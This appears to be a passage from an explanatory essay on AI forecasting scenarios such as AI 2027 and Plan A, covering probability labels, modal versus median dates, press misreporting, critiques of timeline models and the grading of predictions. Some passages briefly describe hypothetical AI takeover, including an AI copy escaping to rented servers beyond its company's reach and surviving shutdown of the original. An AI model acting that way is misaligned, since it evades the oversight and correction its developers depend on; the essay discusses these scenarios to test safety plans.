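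Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, so an expert who expects much less has no lower option to choose. One of the panel's organisers answered that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that the panelists could understand this. He added that the question wasn't designed to capture extreme possibilities and that he wouldn't use it to form a view about them. AI takeover is one of those possibilities. The 23% for rapid progress includes both futures in which AI seizes power and futures in which it cures cancer and does what people ask.

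## Labels that tell the reader how to take a story

Many authors give no probability and instead call their story a warning, an illustration or "a scenario, not a prediction". Such a label is quick to write and leaves intact the detail that makes a story easy to picture. It helps only if readers notice it and understand it as the author meant it.

### What each label commits an author to

| Label | What the author claims | What would count against the author |
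|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Something of this kind could happen | Good evidence that nothing of this kind could |
| Most likely path | No other story in as much detail is more probable | An equally detailed story that is more probable |
| Median forecast | A date or other quantity is as likely to come out above the stated figure as below it | A record of such figures that err mostly in one direction |
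| Recommendation | People should act this way | Evidence that the plan would fail, or that another would do better |
| Warning | Something like this will happen, or easily could, unless people act | Nobody acts, and nothing happens |

The small story from the first section has a probability of about 1.5%, yet its author could honestly call it her most likely path. She would mean that every other equally detailed story is less probable. Readers may take "most likely" to mean "more likely than not", which is a much stronger claim.

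An author can give a median only for a quantity, such as the date when an AI gains control. The small story as a whole can't be a median forecast, because its six steps have no midpoint.

Warnings are hard to judge because they can prevent what they describe. If the company in the small story reads it and secures its servers in time, nobody can tell whether the warning prevented an escape or the AI would never have tried to escape.

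### The most likely year and the median year

Two of these labels, "modal year" and "median year", can apply to the same forecast, but they often refer to different years. The modal year is the year a forecaster thinks most likely for an event. The median year is the year by which she thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. The two differ when an event could come much later than expected but not much earlier. This is usually the case in AI forecasts, since an invention can't arrive before today but might take decades.

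Statisticians often describe such waits with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It has a median m and a spread σ (sigma), and

most likely moment = m × e^(−σ²)

average = m × e^(σ²/2)

With a median of 5 years and a spread of 0.8, the most likely moment is 5 × e^(−0.64), or about 2.6 years away. The average is 5 × e^(0.32), or about 6.9 years, because a few very long waits pull it up.

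| Year from now | Chance that the event happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% |
| 3 | 14% | 26% |
| 4 | 13% | 39% |
| 5 | 11% | 50% |
| 6 | 9% | 59% |
| 7 | 7% | 66% |
| Later | 34% | |

A writer who wants to set this story in the single most likely year should choose the third, but the event has only a 14% chance of happening that year and a 74% chance of happening later. She can expect the story to look too early even if her probabilities are exactly right.

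If she publishes the modal date and someone later asks for her median, a reporter comparing the two will find what looks like a delay of 2.4 years, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

Even the most likely path may not end in the most likely year. Imagine a project with five stages, each of which has a 60% chance of taking one year and otherwise takes three. A writer who picks the likelier outcome at every stage will have the project finish in five years, but the chance that all five stages go that quickly is only about 8%. The most likely total is nine years, with two slow stages.

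### How *AI 2027* got its date

*AI 2027* has a date in its title. When Daniel Kokotajlo began drafting it in January 2024, 2027 was his median year for AGI, as it had been since late 2022. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. His co-author Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, had a median of 2031 by the time the scenario was published.

The AI 2027 team kept 2027 as the date. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that basically all of them considered it one of the most likely years or close to it. He thought a detailed hypothesis was valuable even if it was unlikely to be right.

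Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text, was franker about the reasons in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and that it "would be annoying to change". He suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would move more slowly in about four futures out of five. A scenario can fit this label and still be set in the most likely year. In the lognormal example, the most likely moment is 2.64 years away, and only a fifth of futures are quicker than about 2.55 years.

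Readers of the scenario itself got less help. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* reports that the first footnote described the authors' median timeline as "somewhat longer" than the story's and added that the story "depicts something like our mode". The footnote gave no years, so a reader couldn't tell whether "somewhat longer" meant one year or ten. The preface to the PDF edition warns that much of the scenario is guesswork but doesn't mention a mode or a median.

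Other wording encouraged people to read 2027 as a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" on its website, which could mean a mode, a median or an average, and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". It is partly understandable if readers who had seen the title and those two phrases did not check a footnote about statistics.

The authors considered moving the story back by about a year. They decided to do so only if 2027 stopped looking plausible to them, because the rewrite would take a lot of extra time and wouldn't change any of the implications. One co-author later wrote that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's.

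One critic thought the title "AI 2027" sacrificed credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. An author replied that they had surveyed people before choosing it, that he had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" instead, and that they would probably have changed the title if the critic had objected before publication. A more sympathetic reader argued that people would forgive the title if AI had advanced enough by the end of 2027 that nobody still took it for a normal technology, and that if it hadn't, "AI 2029" would have fared no better.

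That defence works for readers who care mainly about the direction of events, but less well for anyone deciding how far to trust the authors' next date. It also doesn't account for the effect of the title. Far more people see a title than read a footnote, so the year in the title became the label most of them knew.

### The headlines of January 2026

On 22 November 2025, the authors added a paragraph to the scenario's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later. The paragraph didn't give years for those medians.

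At the end of December, they released a new forecasting model with later dates, and newspapers reported that they had postponed their prediction of doom. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It fairly described *AI 2027* as a scenario that "envisions" a superintelligence destroying humanity. But it also reported that AI systems would take longer to code autonomously than he had "initially predicted", which treats the date in the story as his forecast.

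Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went much further, claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. It misreported the plot as well as the forecast, since humanity dies in only one of the scenario's two endings, and not until 2030.

Later that month, AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which sorted the mistakes into three kinds. Some articles implied that the group had been confident of a 2027 date. Others compared the old modal year with new medians, or with the new model's output at median settings. Several also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they were based by default on Lifland's estimates, as stated on the site.

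Both forecasters now expected AGI later, as the newspapers reported, but the newspapers overstated the delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years, and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half. Counting from the modal year, 2027, to Lifland's new median gives a delay of eight years, but this compares a mode with a median, and neither man had announced such a delay.

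The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame for the second mistake, writing that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It also changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's estimates first. A reader of the correction suggested also adopting a fixed vocabulary, with a stated range of probabilities for each word for likelihood. That would help with "likely" and "plausible", but it wouldn't have prevented the confusion over 2027, because "most likely year" was accurate and people still misunderstood it.

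Some readers didn't know how to take the scenario. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a blog post from the same month, introduced it as a paper that "explores (or 'predicts')" an AI explosion leading to human extinction, although the explanatory paragraph had by then been online for two months.

Authors also have to date their labels, because an undated "our median is 2030" soon becomes wrong, even if every reader understands "median". Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. In July 2026, half a year after the headlines about a delay, he gave the end of 2028 as his median for a related milestone, the full automation of AI research.

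### A recommendation with a date in its title

The group's next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026. In the launch post, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the group called it "a recommendation, not a prediction", which avoided the argument over modes and medians. The story shows what the group thinks should happen, and the group considers it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, people allow superintelligence to arrive in 2040. Without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, it would have come in 2030.

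In the story, the two governments agree to slow AI research and monitor each other. They track nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies publish how they train their models, and other firms and countries catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses development once AIs are about as able as the best human experts, and those AIs spend years working on alignment. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a payment to every citizen replaces lost wages. If the deal breaks down, governments are to destroy the data centres built under it, so that nobody can restart the race with more computing power than before.

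The authors sketched four other courses. In a guide to the scenario, Timewell describes them as sabotaging China's AI projects (Plan B), giving up part of America's lead for the sake of safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). According to the guide, the authors consider the full-speed race the most likely course of all, with a chance of 25% to 50%. The group's most detailed story is now about a future it doesn't expect.

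Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, report that the authors give Plan A "or something like it" a 5% to 20% chance. Timewell puts the authors' range for Plan A at 3% to 15%. The first range may be higher because it includes outcomes similar to Plan A, but neither source explains the difference.

Kokotajlo also put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world follows the plan, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combining that figure with the wider range gives

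0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4% to 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%

as the chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and escapes catastrophe. A forecaster who published so unlikely a story as a prediction would look foolish. As a recommendation it can still be sound, because what matters is how the plan compares with the alternatives if people try it, and Kokotajlo thinks every alternative is worse.

The story still contains forecasts despite the label. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explained that the exercise assumes America makes only good choices but requires every other country to behave believably. The authors therefore have to defend the claim that China would agree to the deal. They also estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. If secret projects could move much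 faster, the plan would be bad whether or not any government tried it.

Alexander called the scenario a wish list, and wrote that Kokotajlo meant it partly as a "floor". When a politician proposes to ban data centres or loosen safety rules, voters can ask whether the proposal would lead to something at least as good as Plan A. A reader can use the story this way without believing any of it will happen.

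Axios used other labels for the scenario, calling it a "new warning" in its headline and a "prescription" in the text. Both had some basis. The co-author Thomas Larsen told the Axios reporter that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo", and Kokotajlo said it was still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

The label seems to have worked for the readers who discussed the plan online, since they argued mostly about whether the plan was wise. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader objected that the plan leaves researchers free to publish discoveries that could make a dangerous AI cheap to build. An author answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to it if the political will appeared. He also wrote that the indefinite halt was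 a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Another reader thought the story took too much for granted about politics, because it assumes that leaders will see AI mainly as a contest with China by 2028 and leaves out the possibility that the US government takes over the AI companies.

These people follow the subject closely, and most had probably also read *AI 2027*. Others may remember only that the same group wrote about 2027 and has now written about 2040. A newspaper that reported this as a thirteen-year delay would be wrong, because one date is a forecast and the other is a target.

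### A disclaimer and a falling stock market

A label got a much harsher test in February 2026, when Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. In the story, AI agents replace office workers so quickly that consumer spending collapses, and trouble spreads to private loans and mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38%.

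Citrini's introduction, as reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, includes a clear disclaimer: "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini added that its only aim was to model a possibility others had neglected, and that it hoped to better prepare readers for unlikely but severe losses.

The memo appeared on a Sunday and spread quickly. On Monday, the Dow Jones index fell 800 points. According to the CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street*, the S&P 500 lost more than 1%, and major companies named in the memo lost 4% to 8%. The association wrote that the memo "helped sink" the market.

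Other accounts were more careful about the cause. Fortune (2026) wrote that the memo had "seemingly sparked" the volatility. Bloomberg Government wrote in *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that the week's fall "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", but also recalled a year of earlier AI sell-offs set off by Chinese competition and fears of a bubble. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thought the memo might have played a role and noted that a single day's prices are always hard to explain.

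The fall in the named companies is better evidence that the memo had an effect than the fall in the index, since anything that moved the whole market would have shown up in both. The named companies lost several percentage points more than the index. But Citrini presumably chose companies that looked exposed to AI, and investors already nervous about AI might have sold those first without reading the memo. The memo probably had some effect, but nobody can say how much of the 800-point fall it caused.

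The fall also doesn't prove that investors mistook the story for a forecast, because an investor could take the disclaimer as Citrini intended and still sell. Suppose an investor had never considered such a crash and now gives it a 3% chance. The expected loss is 0.03 × 38%, or about 1.1%, roughly what the index lost that day. Others may have sold because they expected less careful readers to panic.

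Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened some listeners even though the programme occasionally reminded them that it was a drama. People who tuned in late could miss the reminders, just as people who see only a screenshot of a memo dated 2028 can miss its first paragraph. Historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic over the broadcast.

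Critics treated Citrini's scenario much like a forecast. Fortune (2026) reported within days that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had used current economic data to rebut it. This was fair, because a disclaimer about the outcome doesn't exempt the reasoning from criticism. If AI couldn't replace office workers as fast as the story describes, or if new spending would make up for their lost wages, the scenario would be a poor guide even to unlikely risks.

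Prediction markets then turned Citrini's story into a prediction, which Citrini had said it wasn't. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes a bet that pays out if at least three of five economic conditions occur before July 2028, such as unemployment above 10% or a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. By the conjunction rule, this is more probable than all five occurring. The bet also leaves out Citrini's explanation, so it could pay out because of a war or a banking crisis unrelated to AI.

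### Experiments on imagining, labels and vividness

Psychologists have found that people who imagine an event tend to think it more likely afterwards, even when they know they are only imagining it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, John Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to picture either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the victory it had pictured as more likely than the other group did. He found a similar effect when people imagined how a college football team's season would go. The effect occurred even though people had been told to imagine the outcome, which is about as clear a label as an author could give a story.

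Imagining can also change what people do. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest then thought that event more likely to happen to them. They also asked some Arizona homeowners to picture themselves enjoying cable television, and told others only about its advantages. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second. The effect may be weaker for readers of AI scenarios, because they mostly imagine things happening to governments and companies rather than to themselves.

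The effect can also reverse. Steven Sherman, Cialdini and two colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vague and unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to. Picturing a takeover may therefore make it seem more probable to readers if it happens through hacking and bribery, but less probable if it happens through molecular machines, however the two stories are labelled.

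Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested the effect of labelling a story as fact or fiction in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). Their participants read stories, including one about a psychiatric patient who murders a child in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs afterwards matched the story. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed they became or what they believed.

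Warnings about specific errors do little better if they come only at the start. In *Learning Errors From Fiction*, Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) gave students stories containing false statements about the world and later tested their general knowledge. Students warned that the stories might contain errors repeated the false statements as often as students who weren't warned. Students repeated fewer false statements, but still some, when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error while reading.

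This result suggests that reminders inside a story work better than a disclaimer in front of it. *AI 2027* includes some reminders in boxes. In one, it explains why its forecasts become much less reliable after 2026. In another, just before the committee's vote, it compares its authors to people trying to predict the moves of a far better chess player. Such boxes may help people who read the whole scenario, but they can't help those who get the plot from a newspaper.

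Vivid writing seems to matter less than authors hope or critics fear. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the available experiments and found little evidence that presenting information vividly makes it more persuasive. The main exception was that individual cases often influenced people more than statistics did. They suggested that vividness might matter when several things compete for attention. Participants in most laboratory studies have to read what they are given, but people on the internet choose whether to open a scenario. Vividness may therefore do more to attract readers than to convince them.

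*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested how more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain responded to headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but participants remained more concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Headlines are much shorter than scenarios, and the study didn't vary how the headlines' claims were labelled. Researchers could test labels directly by giving several groups the same takeover story, calling it a prediction for one group, an illustration for another and a warning for a third, and then asking everyone how likely a takeover is and what the author had claimed.

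## Published models behind the story, and grading it afterwards

A label explains how an author means a story, but gives readers no reason to believe it. An author can offer a reason by publishing the calculations behind the story's dates and quantities, so that other people can look for mistakes, and by making claims definite enough for people to mark right or wrong later. *AI 2027* came with five research supplements, and its text gives many figures for particular months.

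### From test scores to a date

The supplement that drew the most criticism, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), estimates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story, it arrives in March 2027.

The simpler of the supplement's two methods uses METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The calculation has five steps:

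1. Start from the best horizon in early 2025, 15 minutes, and estimate how long it takes to double. The central estimate was 4.5 months.
2. Decide whether the doubling time will stay the same or shrink. Eli Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.
3. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
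4. Add a few months for making the AI fast and cheap, then shorten the whole wait because AI will speed up AI research.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain estimates, and count how often each date comes out.

With Lifland's estimates, the first method gave a median of August 2027. The second method starts with a guess about when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, then adds time for each gap between those tidy tasks and real work. Lifland's median with this method was December 2028. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to the supplement, got 2032 from its own estimates. It argued in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that an AI able to write about 500 lines of code in a controlled test might still be very far from doing all the coding at an AI company.

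### What titotal found

In June 2025, the physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which examined the method and its code line by line. The main target was the assumption in the second step that each doubling takes 10% less time. Under that assumption, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

| Doublings | Months from the start | Time horizon |
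|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 15.5 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | About 6 weeks of work |
| 20 | 39.5 | About 130 years of work |
| 40 | 44.3 | More than 130 million years of work |

However many doublings an AI needs, together they take no more than 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. This means the starting point hardly matters. If the best AI of 2025 had managed only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter than the real one, the same curve would reach Lifland's ten-year threshold only about eight months later. This calculation leaves out the fourth step, which speeds everything up.

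titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was going 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up one part of that research, the search for better algorithms, by only 3% to 30%. In the second method, the supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use that curve. The forecasters had entered their own dates.

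The broadest objection was that the data don't determine the shape of the trend. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 results about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves could each be defended by ignoring some of the data for a plausible-sounding reason, and their forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

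### What the authors accepted and rejected

The group replied at length in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). It paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each, and accepted that the model had "a few outright errors". The most important was in the fourth step. Lifland had estimated that AI already made research 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between the two, the code took the geometric mean of those figures:

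√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

He had meant to take the mean of the gains alone, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Correcting this moved the median date back by nine months. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors also dropped one of their arguments for shrinking doubling times and agreed that the RE-Bench part had little point.

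They kept the assumption that doubling times shrink, and now think they should have given it a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can't reach with finite computing and software. They also argue that skills such as planning and correcting mistakes help with long tasks of every kind, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two. They would expect an AI with a horizon of nanoseconds to need much longer for each doubling, so they would change the horizon and the doubling time together.

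The reply about nanoseconds is fair, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last rather than 3% less. Lifland admits that the group spent little time comparing formulas, and his own guesses about the difficulty of longer tasks suggested that the chosen formula was too aggressive at short horizons.

A graph on the *AI 2027* website caused more embarrassment. It showed a rising curve, versions of which the authors had also circulated alongside METR's results, and Scott Alexander had called it "AI 2027's prediction". titotal found that the model hadn't produced the curve. Lifland then plotted actual runs of the model that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the graph did not represent a typical run. The group later also found a programming error in the curve.

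The authors apologised, but thought titotal overestimated the mistake's importance. Their curve showed higher horizons for 2025 than the model's central run did, so new results that landed on the curve were ahead of the model, and the authors had understated the evidence for fast progress. That may be right, but readers who took the graph for the model's output still misunderstood what the new results confirmed.

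### A model that readers can adjust

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. It combines the time until coding is automated with the later steps to superintelligence, which the old supplements had treated separately. Its website lets readers change the parameters and see new dates immediately. Anyone could already download the old code, but changing it took some programming.

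The shrinking doubling time shows why this matters. Suppose the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, and a reader changes only how much shorter each later doubling is.

| Reduction with each doubling | Months until the horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45 |
| 8% | 56 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 450 |

These figures come from the simple formula and leave out the effect of AI on research, but they show how much depends on one number that nobody can measure well. Lifland's central estimate for the new model was 8%. Someone who disagrees with the date can now find the assumption behind it. But a reader can also adjust the settings until the model gives the date she already believed in, and the result will look as scientific as anyone else's.

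### Does a model make the story more reliable?

titotal suspected that *AI 2027* had spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that only seemed rigorous. The authors answered that the alternative to a model is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. They never claimed the certainty of physics, and they added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

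The writers took the story's computing figures directly from a supplement forecasting computing power, and largely based the AIs' goals on an early supplement about that subject. But they had set the story's date before the published timelines model existed. The model helped push Kokotajlo's median back to 2028, but the shift was too small to make them change the story.

The timelines model was therefore a loose check on the date. It received perhaps a twentieth of the effort that went into the scenario, and almost none of the scenario's many reviewers seem to have read it. Readers who saw the long supplements and the long list of reviewers could easily have trusted the date more than was justified.

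A single wrong estimate can also make a detailed model wrong. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quoted a passage in which Alexander looked back at an older forecast by Ajeya Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky used to count AI copies. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computing, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, improving by 30% a year gives less than a fourfold gain, while 200% a year gives a 243-fold gain.

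Still, titotal found the error in the fourth step because the authors had published their code. If Kokotajlo had written only that 2027 felt right, critics could have disagreed but not shown him a nine-month mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanked titotal and said that posting a wrong answer at length is how one gets a critique this thorough. Publishing a model improves later versions without making the first one reliable. Even a perfect timelines model would not help predict whether the AI in the story turns against its makers.

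### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Readers can also judge an author by whether earlier predictions came true. Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote it year by year up to 2026, and his group later wrote *AI 2027* in a similar way, period by period. He aimed for a story good enough that he knew of no clearly more plausible one with similar detail.

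The post anticipated training runs costing $100 million, American restrictions on the export of AI chips, and AIs that work through problems step by step. Other predictions were wrong. In the story, AIs match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in an online league in 2022. Kokotajlo also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which has happened much less than he described.

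Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that someone who didn't notice the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 post might take it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the previous four years. He is a sympathetic judge, since he was introducing the scenario he had written with Kokotajlo. People also remember the post because it did well. Many others made predictions in 2021, and some would have looked good by luck, although luck is a less likely explanation the more details a prediction gets right.

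### Marking the predictions for 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the first part of the newer scenario with what happened. For each figure, it estimates how fast reality was moving relative to the story. A score of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. Averaging the scores within categories such as computing power and money, then combining the categories, gave about 65% of the predicted pace.

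At that pace, the 21 months from the story's publication to the beginning of 2027 would take about 32 months, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would take about 51. The story's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

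Individual predictions varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the story predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best system reached only 74.5%, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

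Coding horizons advanced at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model, but at only 66% of the pace in the faulty graph. The same progress could therefore be judged slightly faster than forecast or about a third slower, depending on which published curve a reader took to be the intended forecast.

They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. AI agents appeared but struggled to gain wide use, while more specialised ones began to change programming. The race between companies was closer than in the story, with the leader zero to two months ahead of its American rivals instead of three to nine. They conceded that one of the successful predictions, about how companies train AIs to follow written rules, was already true when the story was published.

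The group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75% in July 2026 and to between 70% and 90% in August. Some of the rise may come from grading different predictions, because the August assessment left out the benchmark scores from mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench. The group also recorded clear misses in August. The Chinese government had apparently not brought the country's AI projects together as it does in the story, and a survey showed no increase in the share of people who named AI as an important problem.

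### The figures for 2026

Readers can already check some of the story's figures for 2026. Its leading company, OpenBrain, takes in $35 billion in revenue that year and ends it with an annualised revenue of $55 billion, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company whose annualised revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $18 billion to $55 billion would take in about $33 billion during the year, so the two figures are consistent.

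Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at almost $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). If either report is right, a real company reached OpenBrain's $55 billion months early. Comparing these run rates with the $35 billion instead would make the story look wrong by a factor of about two, but the companies' revenue for 2026 won't be known until the year is over.

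Real valuations are still behind the scenario's, in which OpenBrain is worth $2.5 trillion by 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026) says OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

The horizon prediction is definite, but it may be impossible to grade because the test is too easy. A central run of the old model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, even at the easier standard of 50% success.

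### What a good grade leaves open

The main weakness of these grades is that Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they preferred the lower result from averaging the categories, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. That choice was reasonable, and they published every figure in a spreadsheet. The qualitative verdicts leave more room for generosity. They wrote that "the spirit of the prediction" about autonomous agents was correct, although the story said people would use agents through office chat programs, which hadn't happened much. One reader asked how they could grade the gap between companies without naming the leader.

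Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written jointly with the AI Futures Project, offers a limited comparison with a survey of other people's forecasts for the same year. Those forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the best score was 81%, and they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. The scenario's errors were therefore fairly typical of people who follow AI closely.

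Measuring the pace also assumes that the world is following the story. Kokotajlo's method includes a check on whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but the authors decide when that has happened. If AI progress stopped for good, a score based on pace would at first show only that events were behind the story's schedule.

The largest limit of the grading is that it covers none of the takeover. The predictions for 2025 mostly continue existing trends in spending, computing power and test scores, and the authors call their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than what follows. The later part depends on things like what the AIs want. Lifland told AXRP that this is very hard to predict, and that the group forced itself to choose something specific anyway.

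The small story from the first section shows how little an early success can add to a story's probability. It comes true in 15 futures out of 1,000. Suppose its author had also predicted rapid growth in AI revenue, which happens in 90% of those futures and in 60% of the others. Once the growth has happened, 13.5 of the 15 futures remain, along with 591 of the other 985, so the story's probability rises from 1.5% to about 2.2%. The author deserves credit for the revenue forecast, but there is no takeover in most of the futures where revenue grows rapidly.

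Grading partly answers the objection that stories of doom can't be tested, because a scenario that makes predictions about weaker systems for specific dates can be proved wrong early. Grading can't yet do this for claims about alignment. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that a claim that a model is aligned, unlike a benchmark score, can't be checked until something goes badly wrong.

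### Stories as tests of plans

The AI Futures Project has another argument for writing scenarios that doesn't depend on their coming true. Its blog post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals for handling advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Trying to write the story exposes weak points that a general argument can hide, and the proposal's writers can then fix them.

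Suppose the company in the small story promises to shut its AI down if a copy ever escapes. Writing the scene reveals a flaw in this sensible-sounding plan. The copy is running under a false name on rented servers that the company can't access, and shutting down the original doesn't stop the copy. The company needs a way to find escaped copies and an agreement with the firms that own the servers. The plan has this flaw even though the story has only a 1.5% chance of coming true, and would still have it if the AI stole its money instead of earning it.

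In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* to the war games that armed forces run about an invasion of Taiwan, which can't predict the course of a war but can leave the players less surprised by one.

A story used to test a plan still has to be plausible. If the plan fails only because the AI builds machines that physics forbids, that failure is no reason to change the plan. One story also tests a plan against only one course of events, and a government that prepared only for the world of *AI 2027* might do badly in a world with ten equal competitors. The writer may also unknowingly favour her own proposal by giving it a helpful President or a cooperative China.

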